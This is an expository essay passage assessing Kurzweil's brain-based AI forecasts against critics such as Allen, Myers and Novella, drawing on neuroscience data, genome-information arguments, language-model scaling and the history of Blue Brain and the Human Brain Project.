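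### Measuring the brake

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb provided a way to measure the complexity brake in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of whatever a field is trying to improve, divided by the number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. If research productivity stays constant, there is no brake.

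"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports a brake in almost every field it covers, including Kurzweil's favourite example, computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip had grown steadily by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, but by 2014 keeping up that rate took 18 times as many researchers, which means research productivity had fallen by nearly 7% a year. In drug development, approvals of new drugs per researcher fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2015. Across the whole American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

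A small extension of Kurzweil's model shows what this does to an exponential trend. Let A be the level of a technology, S the number of researchers, and α a constant. Then

(dA/dt)/A = αS × A^(−β)

where β is the strength of the brake. With β = 0, a fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth. With β above zero, researchers have to multiply just to keep the growth rate where it is. If A grows at a steady rate g while S grows at rate n, the two sides balance only when n = βg, so β = n/g. For chips this is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. Each doubling of the transistor count makes the next percentage gain about 15% harder. For the economy as a whole β is about 3, and each doubling makes further gains roughly eight times as hard.

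So Allen and Greaves were right that advances make later advances harder, even in computing. But transistor counts still grew exponentially for four decades because chip companies kept increasing their research effort. If they had held that effort constant, growth would have fallen to half its original rate after about fourteen years, according to the formula. Whether a complexity brake stops a field therefore depends on the brake's strength and on how much money the field keeps receiving.

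Brain science has not had that kind of steady increase. National Institutes of Health funding for the BRAIN Initiative, the main American programme for new neuroscience tools, grew from $46 million in 2014 to $680 million in 2023 but had fallen to $321 million by 2025. Other countries and private institutes also fund such work, but none has a business that grows with each advance, as the chip industry does.

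In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording measured progress in the field by counting how many individual neurons researchers could record at the same time. The number had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s and had reached the low hundreds. At that rate, recording the whole human brain would take about 29 more doublings, or some 200 years. Ten years later, a group at Rockefeller University used a new kind of microscope to follow about a million neurons in a mouse. Its method tracks slow changes in calcium instead of electrical signals, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a new technique had overtaken an old one, as Kurzweil said happens. However, the trend measures how much data researchers can collect, while Allen and Greaves were writing about how much researchers understand.

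### Understanding the brain

Neuroscientists' own accounts of their field mostly support Allen and Greaves on the need for deep understanding. In 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey that asked 312 neuroscientists how the brain stores long-term memories. About 70% thought it stores them mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, but there was no consensus on which physical features matter or how finely they would have to be measured. Kurzweil's programme of extracting the brain's methods would require answers to at least some of these basic questions.

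Also in 2025, the Cogitate Consortium reported a test of two leading theories of consciousness that supporters of both helped design. The team recorded the brain activity of 256 people, and the results contradicted important predictions of each theory. A machine might do intellectual work without being conscious, so the gap in knowledge about consciousness matters less to the 2029 forecast than the one about memory.

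The evidence on whether the brain is repetitive is more favourable to Kurzweil. In 2023, researchers at the Allen Institute published an atlas of the mouse brain that sorts its cells into more than 5,300 groups by the genes they use. A Swedish-led team found over 3,300 groups in the human brain. The lists grew far longer as the tools improved, as expected under the complexity brake. But a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so an average group contains tens of millions of cells. Both atlases show the greatest variety in older parts of the brain, such as the brainstem, and less in the cortex, where Kurzweil expected his repeated mechanism.

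Cells of the same type can connect in different ways, and finding a repeated structure does not explain it. Neuroscientists have known about columns in the cortex since the 1950s. In 2005 Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed half a century of research on them, and their title called the column "a structure without a function". Neuroscientists have found much of the repetition Kurzweil predicted, but not the method he expected to find with it.

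### Copying a brain

Some writers think that Allen and Greaves were wrong to demand understanding at all. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argues that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Commenters in a forum thread, *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, report that the economist Robin Hanson had also criticized Allen's reasoning, though one dismissed Hanson's arguments as his usual ones. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson says that an emulation requires good models of how each type of brain cell takes in signals and sends them on, but not a theory of how the cells together produce thought.

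An experiment on a computer chip shows the difference between these two kinds of understanding. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used the methods of neuroscience to study the MOS 6502, the processor in several early home computers and games consoles. They had a complete map of its roughly 3,500 transistors and could record everything the chip did while it ran *Donkey Kong* and two other games. They disabled one transistor at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage, and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. Each of these performs a simple step that the game happens to need, so calling one a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" would be misleading. None of the methods revealed how the processor is organised.

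Allen and Greaves were therefore right that a complete diagram does not explain how a system works. But the chip Jonas and Kording studied was a simulation that enthusiasts had built from photographs of the circuit, and it ran the games correctly. The simulation required the wiring and the behaviour of a transistor, but not a theory of the processor or of *Donkey Kong*.

This supports Hanson in principle, but engineers already knew exactly what a transistor does, and neurons are much harder to characterize. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London reported in 2021 that an artificial neural network needed between five and eight layers to reproduce the input and output of one detailed model of a rat's cortical neuron. Nobody knows how much that model leaves out.

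A simulation might work even if its synapses are not measured exactly. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder tested about 20 million versions of a model of the circuit that controls part of a lobster's stomach. Hundreds of thousands of them, with very different settings, produced a rhythm like the real one. The correct rhythm therefore does not prove that the settings are correct, and a model that matches the animal in one condition may fail in another.

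The complexity brake therefore applies mainly at the level of cells when the goal is to copy a brain. Scanning does not get round it, as Cannon suggests, but copying a brain is a smaller problem than understanding all of cognition. Even so, the median estimate among neuroscientists in the 2025 survey put the first emulation of a human brain at around 2125.

### Building AI from scratch

Allen and Greaves wrote that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". Their argument applies to AI built from scratch only if this is true. If engineers can build capable machines without that understanding, slow progress in neuroscience need not delay them.

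Kurzweil had noticed the weakness, and wrote in his reply that much of AI had "progressed without significant insight" into how the brain does similar things. He also had good evidence that software can improve quickly. A 2010 report by President Obama's science advisers described a production-planning problem that would have taken a computer 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. But the problem had a precise mathematical definition from the start, while Allen and Greaves were asking for programs that could do things nobody knew how to define.

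Language models, which are neural networks that learn by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text in a very large collection of writing, later provided such programs. Most current ones use the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation. It borrows the loose idea of connected artificial neurons but does not depend on a theory of how people think. These systems can easily work out that a tightrope walker has good balance. One commenter in the 2011 forum thread predicted that when a machine could do this, human-level AI would probably not be far away. The commenter now appears to have overestimated how much the example would prove, since language models passed the tightrope test years ago and still failed at plenty of ordinary work.

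Allen and Greaves were closer to the truth about the order of learning. A language model first acquires broad knowledge and then receives more specialised training, much as they said children do. They had identified a real fault in the AI of 2011, but correcting it took large amounts of text and computing instead of a new science of cognition.

The work did get harder in another way. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error is proportional to the amount of computing raised to the power of about −0.05. On that formula, halving the error takes about a million times as much computing. This is also a brake, but companies could counter it by spending more. Better methods helped too. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. But the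 number of people working on AI also rose steeply in those years, so these gains do not mean that ideas had become easier to find.

Allen continued to fund research into the problem he had described. He founded the Allen Institute for AI in 2014 and committed another $125 million to it in February 2018, partly to give machines common sense. One of its projects, Aristo, was a program that took school science exams. In 2016, the institute held a public contest on eighth-grade questions, and the best of several hundred teams scored about 60%. By 2019, Aristo was scoring over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York's eighth-grade exam. Its developers attributed most of the improvement to language models.

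## Whether the genome shows that the brain's design is simple

Kurzweil relied partly on the size of the human genome when he rejected Allen's claim that every structure in the brain is distinct. Almost everything a fertilised egg inherits is in its DNA, so Kurzweil concludes that the brain's inborn design cannot contain more information than the DNA does. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he put the useful information in the genome at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. He repeated the argument at a conference in August 2010, and the biologist P. Z. Myers, who also criticised the Countdown chart, attacked it within days.

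### From three billion letters to a million lines

Each letter of DNA is one of four chemicals and takes two bits to record, so the three billion letters of the human genome hold six billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Kurzweil rounds this to 800 million. He said the genome is so repetitive that lossless compression, which allows the original to be rebuilt exactly, would shrink it to about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain. At 25 bytes a line, those 25 million bytes make a million lines of code. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quotes a press report that the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain.

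No program comes close to compressing the genome to 50 million bytes. The best ones need about 1.6 bits per letter, or roughly 600 million bytes in total, because the copies of a repeated sequence have picked up different mutations and no longer match. To reach 50 million, Kurzweil would have to discard most of the genome, which may be reasonable. In 2014 a team at Oxford estimated that natural selection preserves 8.2% of the human genome, or about 60 million bytes. A comparison of 240 mammal species in 2023 raised that estimate to at least 10.7%, or 80 million. So Kurzweil's total is about the right size, though he gave the wrong reason for it. He guessed that half of it describes the brain, but assigning all of it to the brain would only double his figure for the brain.

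A complete list of the brain's connections would be far longer than Kurzweil's 25 million bytes. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so even a list of 100 trillion connections that recorded only where each one ended would take up 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 450 terabytes. That is 18 million times Kurzweil's figure.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) make a similar comparison in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* and include a worm. *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection between them takes about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold 200 million bits, about two thousand times as many as the table needs. The human genome is only about thirty times as long as the worm's, but listing the wiring of the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, which is 100,000 to a million times what the genome can hold.

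Nobody in this dispute thinks the human genome lists the brain's connections. It has to contain rules for making them, and *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) draws the same conclusion from the mismatch between the genome's capacity and the number of connections. Kurzweil told Lanier that the early wiring includes a lot of randomness, which experience then organises. He and Myers disagreed about whether a small set of rules makes the brain simple.

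### The exchange with Myers

Myers denied that the genome contains the brain's design. He described it as a set of molecular tools with conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings. The brain forms in a growing embryo as billions of cells interact, each behaving according to its neighbours and its history. In his terms, the genome is the data and development is the program. Getting a brain from DNA would therefore require simulating all of development.

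One of Myers's examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps control how cells grow and multiply. He says that Kurzweil's compression would reduce it to about 12 bytes. That figure is too low, because the savings would come mostly from discarding DNA that does not code for proteins, and the RHEB sequence takes 138 bytes at two bits a letter. But his point does not depend on the number. Biologists could not read RHEB's role from its sequence, so they had to alter one protein at a time and measure the effect on the others.

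Myers also pointed out that nobody could yet calculate how a protein folds from its sequence, which he considered an essential first step. He predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to describe all the functions of an unknown protein from its sequence. He was right about that, but in November 2020 AlphaFold, a neural network from Google's sister company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most proteins in an international contest about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. It had learned from known structures and did not simulate the physics of folding. Myers had assumed that researchers would have to work through every step of the biology in order, but AlphaFold allowed them to bypass one of the hardest steps.

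Kurzweil replied that he had predicted we would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one, and had never proposed to derive the brain from DNA. He said he had offered the genome as an upper limit, to answer people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. In his words, "the information in the genome constrains the amount of information in the brain" before the brain interacts with its environment.

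Myers, in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, answered that the date had never been his main concern. He objected that Kurzweil had no measure of how much neuroscientists knew or how much they still had to learn. He also rejected the upper limit, arguing that when a process starts with a small amount of information and other sources keep adding to it, the initial amount does not limit the complexity of the result. He compared Kurzweil's reasoning to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that operating systems and computer games must be simple.

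The comparison with a processor and its software works for an adult brain, which has taken in decades of experience, but less well for the inborn design, whose complexity Kurzweil wanted to put an upper bound on. Anyone who builds a new processor still needs software that people have written, whereas a child's brain acquires its contents by learning. If engineers could build a machine that learned as a newborn does, it could acquire the rest for itself.

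The neurologist Steven Novella took a position between the two men, though closer to Myers. Novella (2010), in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, agreed with Kurzweil that computer modelling of the brain was making progress and would eventually succeed, and he thought Myers had been too harsh. But Kurzweil's limit applied to a brain that had not yet interacted with its environment, and Novella argued that no such brain exists, because the environment helps to build it. The visual cortex develops properly only if the eyes send it signals, and the language areas need exposure to language.

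Experiments support part of this. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one of a kitten's eyes shut for its first few months, and afterwards very few cells in its visual cortex responded to that eye. But much of the brain's structure forms without input from the senses. In 2000 a Dutch-led team reported on mice with a mutation that stopped their neurons from releasing any chemical messengers. Their brains still developed normal layers, pathways and synapses before birth, although the neurons then began to die and the mice could not survive. The idea of a brain without experience is therefore more realistic than Novella suggested, even if such a brain cannot do much.

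Novella also expected something like the complexity brake to slow brain research. He contrasted the Human Genome Project, where he thought the last tenth was no harder than the first, with speech recognition, where accuracy had become harder to improve. Later developments weakened both examples. The genome project left out about 8% of the sequence, mostly long repetitive stretches, and researchers did not complete the sequence until 2022. Speech recognition improved rapidly after researchers adopted neural networks, and by 2017 Microsoft's system made about as many errors as professional transcribers on a standard set of telephone calls. Novella gave no date for an artificial brain because he thought nobody yet knew how hard the problem was.

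### What a short description is worth

Mathematicians can make the disagreement more precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length depends on which machine runs the program. Let K_U(x) be the complexity of an object x on machine U. If another machine, V, can imitate U with the help of an extra program of length c, then

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

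In Kurzweil's argument, the genome is the program, U is a fertilised egg developing in a womb, and V is a computer. His estimate of a million lines of code leaves out c, the code a computer would need to do what the egg and the womb do with DNA. This objection is the strongest form of Myers's point about development.

The value of c may be fairly small. The laws that govern molecules take only a few pages to write down, and although an egg also contains a lot of working machinery, the mother's cells built most of it from much the same genes. But the formula limits only the program's length, not its running time. Even if a program that grew a baby from its chemistry were short, nobody could run it. Detailed simulations of biological molecules can follow about a billion atoms for a tiny fraction of a second, and a newborn baby has more than 10²⁶ atoms.

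A practical program would have to leave out the chemistry and describe the brain at a higher level, for instance in terms of how its circuits learn. The size of the genome does not show how long that program would be. It might be shorter than a million lines, because a machine does not have to grow its own cells, or longer, because a fast method can take more code than a slow one.

Short programs can also be extremely hard to understand. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that follows a table of rules. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops, though its table takes fewer than 50 bits to write down. Mathematicians did not prove until 2024 that no other machine of that size runs longer before stopping. By comparison, Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are 200 million bits.

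The genome argument does refute the claim Kurzweil said he was answering. If rules of this size can produce a newborn's brain, the design does not consist of trillions of unrelated details that engineers would have to enter one by one. The rest of the 450 terabytes comes from chance and experience. A 2006 study estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, so two eyes would send 450 terabytes in under nine years of waking life. The brain keeps only a small part of this, but an adult's wiring could still contain far more information than the genome.

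### The genomic bottleneck

Neuroscientists have since made the mismatch between genome and wiring a subject of research. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that animals are born with highly structured wiring, which lets them learn very quickly, and that most of their behaviour does not come from clever learning. A spider, for example, can build a web soon after birth. Zador argues that evolution has had to compress the instructions for this wiring through what he calls a "genomic bottleneck".

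Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested the idea with artificial neural networks. They used a large network to recognise handwritten digits and a much smaller one to represent the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label of ones and zeros, like a set of chemical markers. The small network took the labels of two neurons and calculated how strong the connection between them should be.

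The researchers trained the large network on digits for a few steps, and then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections. They rebuilt the large network from the small one's approximation and repeated the cycle. In effect they were looking for a genome G that minimised

J = E₀(G) + λH(G)

where E₀ is the error rate of the newly built network before it has any training of its own, H is the size of the genome, and λ sets how much size matters. In practice they fixed the size and minimised the error.

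| Network | Digits correct before any training |
|---|---|
| Random connections | 10% |
| Built from a genome 1,038 times smaller | 79% |
| Built from a genome 322 times smaller | 94% |

With full training and no bottleneck, the large network reached about 98% accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the connections from the small network, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. The small network had therefore captured a particular pattern of wiring, not just a sensible range of connection strengths.

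The compressed digit network learned a related task, using pictures of clothing, slightly more slowly than a network that started from random connections. With harder problems, however, the researchers found that compression did help networks adapt to new tasks. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the method to networks with feedback loops and separate modules. The compressed networks did as well as directly trained ones on two tasks, and the paper suggests that a network's size and complexity may depend only partly on how hard its task is.

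These experiments support Kurzweil's claim that a small set of rules can specify a large working circuit. They give less support to the idea that such rules are easy to find. Shuvaev's team got the small network by repeatedly training the large one, so they needed a working solution before they could compress it. Evolution did the equivalent work in nature. *The Genomic Code* (2024) describes the genome as a compressed model that evolution produced over many generations and that each embryo unpacks. The compression in nature is also far greater. In *DNA to AI*, a press release about Shuvaev's paper, Diamond puts it at 400,000-fold, beyond anything current technology can match.

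Language models are a more familiar example of a small program producing a large network. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) compares how brains grow under a limited genome with how these models grow. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a popular teaching program, defines a language model in about 300 lines of code and trains it with about 300 more. Its standard training run takes four days on eight processors and reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. That version has 124 million adjustable numbers, which take up about 250 million bytes. At Kurzweil's 25 bytes a line, the code is about 17,000 times smaller than the model it produces.

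Most of the difference comes from the training data, which for nanoGPT is about nine billion words and word fragments from the web. Here too, a short program depends on far more complicated machinery, since nanoGPT's 600 lines need software libraries and chips to run. Researchers also spent decades finding a design that worked.

Still, Kurzweil was closer to the truth about how much code a capable machine would require than the people who expected trillions of lines. Much larger language models use similar designs, with more data and computing power and a lot of extra engineering. But none of their developers derived the design from the genome, and the design's success does not show that the brain works the same way.

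### One circuit, 300 million times

In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil tried to describe the brain's method directly, focusing on the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex and exists only in mammals. He told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that "neocortex is neocortex" and that all of it runs the same algorithm. In his theory, the neocortex is a hierarchy of about 300 million modules, each made of about 100 neurons and able to learn one pattern. That would total 30 billion neurons, nearly twice the roughly 16 billion that researchers have counted in the human cortex. He had earlier put the number of modules at a billion, so these are loose estimates.

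The philosopher Colin McGinn explains the theory in a review that Berfrois' *Mind Out* reprints in part. Low-level modules respond to the crossbar and the two slanting lines of a letter A, and send signals to a module for the whole letter. The letter modules then send signals to a module for the word APPLE. Some features count for more than others. Signals also travel down the hierarchy, so after the letters APPL, the module for E responds to less evidence. This is how people can read a smudged word or recognise a face in shadow.

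Kurzweil's best evidence that the neocortex uses the same method throughout is that one region can take over another's function. In experiments published in 2000, Mriganka Sur and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals treated the signals as light. But the cells were arranged by angle in a less orderly way than in a normal visual cortex, so the two regions were not completely interchangeable.

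McGinn thought Kurzweil had mistaken a theory of perception for a theory of the mind. He said that emotion, imagination, reasoning, intention, pain and itches have nothing to do with recognising patterns. Two months before the review, Kurzweil had told O'Keefe that emotion was not a sideshow and that humour and love were at the cutting edge of human intelligence. These remarks show that he did not ignore feelings, but they do not explain how his modules would produce them.

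McGinn's argument is less convincing about reasoning. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers train such models to learn patterns in text, then reward them for correct answers. The results show that a system built from learned patterns can do much more than perceive, though they do not prove that people reason in the same way.

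McGinn also accused Kurzweil of the homunculus fallacy, treating parts of the brain as if they were little people who could read and recognise things. Joe Herbert, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that groups of neurons do recognise things, even though nobody knows how. McGinn replied that wings enable a bird to fly, but the bird does the flying. He also accepted that all mental activity depends on the brain. His complaint is therefore mostly about wording and gives no reason to think that a machine with the right circuits would fail.

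In a review for *The New Yorker*, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that only the name of the theory was new. The theory resembled the neocognitron, a layered model of vision from 1980, and more recent work by the inventor Jeff Hawkins. Marcus wanted to see a working computer model, and he noted that many programs with a similar approach had performed poorly.

He was right about originality, but the evidence on performance was already changing. In October 2012, a month before the book came out, a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. AlexNet's design grew out of the neocognitron. The result supported the general idea of a learned hierarchy but not Kurzweil's version of it, because he was unimpressed by neural networks and preferred the statistical methods from his own speech-recognition business.

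Kurzweil also expected machines to learn differently from the way language models do. In *How to Make a Mind* (2013), an extract from the book, he says that a hierarchy can learn only one or two levels at a time. He would start with networks that could already recognize speech and print, and have them read the same documents repeatedly to learn more abstract ideas. A separate module would search for contradictions in the system's beliefs. Language models did learn from enormous amounts of text, as he proposed, but training adjusts all their layers together, and most have no such module.

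Kurzweil later helped to build the kind of working model that Marcus had asked for. He joined Google in December 2012, and in 2017 he and his colleague Brian Strope described a new version of Smart Reply, a feature that suggests short answers to emails. It used a hierarchy of neural network modules that learned to recognise sequences, and it ran more efficiently than the earlier version. This showed that a design loosely based on his theory could do a small but useful job.

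### How uniform the cortex is

Myers and Novella accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements many times, but they denied that the copies were interchangeable. Myers wrote that each pyramidal neuron, the most common type in the cortex, is as unique as a snowflake. Novella said that every repetition comes with a new and meaningful set of connections. He thought the primary visual cortex, where neurons form an orderly map of what the eyes see, was an unusually easy case that researchers should not take as typical.

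Language models show how Kurzweil and his critics could both be partly right. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has 96 layers with the same design, so a programmer can define one layer and have the computer repeat it. After training, every layer contains different numbers and does different work. The model therefore combines the repetitive design that Kurzweil attributed to the brain with the important differences between parts that his critics emphasized. Whether the cortex is similar depends on how much its regions differ before learning.

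Newer studies have found that regions of the cortex share many cell types but also differ from one another. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues at the Allen Institute sorted nearly 24,000 cells from two distant regions of the mouse cortex into 133 types by the genes they used. The two regions shared almost all their types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other cells. But most types of excitatory neuron, which pass signals on and make up most of the cortex's neurons, appeared in only one region. In 2023 another team examined more than a million cells from eight regions of the human cortex. All eight had the same 24 broad classes of cell in different proportions, and the primary visual cortex stood out because it had several specialised types.

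Cell size and density vary too. Guy Elston found that in macaque monkeys, pyramidal neurons in parts of the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, had more than ten times as many dendritic spines as those in the primary visual cortex. Spines are the small bumps where a neuron receives most of its excitatory signals, so a prefrontal cell can combine far more of these signals. A module of 100 neurons would therefore have very different capacities in the two areas.

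These differences count against Kurzweil's picture of one standard module, although similar circuits could still share a learning rule while having different numbers of cells and connections. An engineer who copied the circuit from the visual cortex 300 million times would leave out differences found in every healthy brain, and nobody yet knows which of them matter for thinking.

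## Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project as a test of a ten-year promise

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), wanted to simulate the cortex's varied cells on a supercomputer and see what they did together. He did not think anyone had to explain the cortex before copying it. In July 2009 he told the TED Global conference in Oxford that building a human brain was "not impossible" and that "we can do it in 10 years", according to Fildes in *Artificial brain '10 years away'*. He said that if it worked, he would send a hologram to TED to talk.

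Markram had led the Blue Brain Project, a collaboration between EPFL and IBM, since 2005. Lehrer (2008) reports in *Out of the Blue* that Terrence Sejnowski had called the project "bound to fail" because the mind was still too mysterious to model. Markram replied that this was why he wanted to model it, since the best way to find out how something works is to build it. In less than two years his team simulated a column of rat cortex, and Lehrer concluded that the sceptics had mostly been wrong. That was a fair verdict on the first phase, but the column had about 10,000 neurons, and a human brain has more than eight million times as many.

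Markram also had strict views about what counted as a simulation, and wanted every neuron to have its branches and its own electrical properties. In November 2009 the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha announced that his team had simulated a brain on the scale of a cat's. Modha had treated each neuron as a single point, and Markram called the work a "hoax" and a "scam" in an open letter, according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*

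### What Kurzweil took from Markram

Kurzweil used Markram's work in *How to Create a Mind* as evidence for his theory of repeated modules. In 2011 Rodrigo Perin, Thomas Berger and Markram reported that pyramidal neurons in rat cortex form groups of a few dozen cells, with connections so predictable that experience could not have shaped them much. They speculated that these groups were "Lego-like" building blocks of perception. Kurzweil thought the groups resembled his modules of about 100 neurons. However, the cells in a group were usually more than a tenth of a millimetre apart, with other groups interlaced between them, and nobody had shown that a group recognises a pattern.

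The book also describes Blue Brain and gives 2023 as its target for simulating a full brain. Kurzweil valued such simulations but thought one with full molecular detail would run too slowly unless its builders replaced parts of it with simpler models. For human-level intelligence, he wanted a "functional algorithmic model", which reproduces the brain's methods without simulating its chemistry.

Speed mattered to Kurzweil because a simulated brain would have to learn. In Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain*, he argues that an electronic neocortex without any education would behave like a newborn, and suggests that one computer could teach another. A simulation that ran 32 times slower than a real brain would need 640 years to simulate twenty years of ordinary experience.

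When O'Keefe asked in 2013 how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, Kurzweil answered, "On that question I've consistently said 2029." Markram had promised a biological model of the brain by 2019. Kurzweil promised a machine that could do what a brain does, which did not require Markram's model. But both men believed that data about the brain would soon be good enough to build from, and Markram's projects tested that belief.

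### Building a piece of rat cortex

Markram, Muller and colleagues give the fullest account of the method in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015). They modelled about a third of a cubic millimetre of cortex in two-week-old rats, from an area that processes touch from the hind limb.

The laboratory had already recorded the electrical activity of more than 14,000 neurons in slices of tissue. It had stained 2,052 of them well enough for experts to classify their shapes, and had turned 1,009 into three-dimensional digital models. The team sorted the cells into 55 types by shape and layer, and into 207 when it added their electrical behaviour. It then copied each digital neuron about thirty times on average, with small random variations, and placed about 31,000 neurons in a virtual block, following the measured density of each layer.

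The team inferred which cells connected to which rather than measuring it. Its program found places where the branches of two virtual neurons came close together, then removed contacts until the remaining synapses matched experimental averages. This left about eight million connections, with between four and five synapses each on average.

Next, the computer calculated how the voltage changed in every cell. It divided each neuron into many short compartments and, for each compartment i, solved an equation of the form

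C dVᵢ/dt = −Σₖ gₖ(Vᵢ − Eₖ) + Σⱼ (Vⱼ − Vᵢ)/Rᵢⱼ + Iᵢ

Here V is the voltage and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The first sum is the current of ions through each kind of channel k in the membrane, where gₖ measures how easily they pass and Eₖ is the voltage at which the flow stops. The second sum is the current from neighbouring compartments through a resistance R, and Iᵢ is the current from synapses. Because many channels open or close as the voltage changes, a large enough input makes the neuron fire. The computer repeats the calculation tens of thousands of times for each second of simulated activity.

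Finally, the researchers compared the model with experiments they had not used to build it. It reproduced a range of results from tissue slices and living animals, and they did not adjust its settings to fit each one. The network could also switch sharply between firing in unison and firing irregularly, depending on conditions such as the amount of calcium around the cells.

This was an achievement, since a model built from scattered measurements could easily have gone silent or had something like a seizure. But the tests concerned patterns of firing, and a block of cortex this size has no behaviour to compare with an animal's. The model also left out blood vessels, the brain's supporting cells, the chemicals that adjust whole circuits during sleep or attention, and the changes in synapses that allow learning. It lacked two types of pyramidal cell in the deepest layer because the stains were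 too poor to reconstruct them.

The connections were the weakest part. About 960 million connections are possible among 31,000 neurons. If nothing else is known, recording which eight million exist takes roughly 67 million bits. Averages can supply only some of that information, and the program filled in the rest by chance. Also in 2015, Narayanan Kasthuri and colleagues mapped the synapses in a much smaller block of mouse cortex and found that closeness alone does not predict which neurons connect. Markram's program did not rely on closeness alone, but it could not determine which contacts a particular rat had kept.

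Markram's approach assumes that these details average out. Every rat has different wiring and all of them have a working cortex, so a typical circuit might work too. In 2002, however, Jorge Golowasch and colleagues averaged the settings of model neurons that all fired in the same pattern and got a neuron that fired in a different one. A statistical model may still be good enough for studying how activity spreads through the cortex, but it cannot contain anything that a particular animal has learned.

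### The Human Brain Project and the revolt against it

In January 2013, the European Commission selected Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes, which let him try his method on a far larger scale. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) put the planned cost at €1.19 billion over ten years. Work began in October 2013, which moved the deadline for a simulated human brain from 2019 to 2023.

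The Commission never planned to pay the whole amount. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, explain that a core team was to receive about €430 million, while scientists elsewhere would have to raise most of the rest and get the project managers' approval for their work. The project therefore needed the goodwill of neuroscientists, whose support it would soon lose.

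In the spring of 2014, Markram and the other two members of the executive committee proposed cutting the part of the project that studied cognition, which would remove 18 laboratories. On 7 July, 154 researchers sent the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They objected to the project's narrow scientific approach and to how its leaders ran it, and asked for a stricter review. If the review could not fix these problems, they wanted the money to go to ordinary neuroscience grants. They also pledged not to apply for partner projects unless the Commission acted. More than 800 scientists eventually signed, according to Scientific American.

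Some of the anger was about money and control, but the critics also had a scientific argument. Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent, who had both initially joined the project, wrote that a large simulation makes little sense unless data constrain it and researchers use it to test precise hypotheses. Neuroscientists had no detailed connectome to guide the simulation, and nobody had formulated the hypotheses. Supporters often pointed out that biologists had once criticised the Human Genome Project too. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had a well-defined goal and mostly technical problems.

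Markram saw the dispute differently, telling Scientific American in *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* that parts of the field "were not ready to be united under a single vision". Neuroscientists were divided, as he said, but a plan to combine a whole field's data cannot succeed if much of the field refuses to take part.

A mediation committee of 27 scientists examined both sides' arguments, and all but two of them agreed with the critics on almost every point. In its March 2015 report, the committee told the project to choose concrete objectives it could reach in time and to bring cognitive neuroscience back. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) adds that the committee wanted the planned simulation broken into smaller pieces. The board of directors had already voted in February to disband the three-person executive,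 and Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* reports that a governing board of 22 replaced it.

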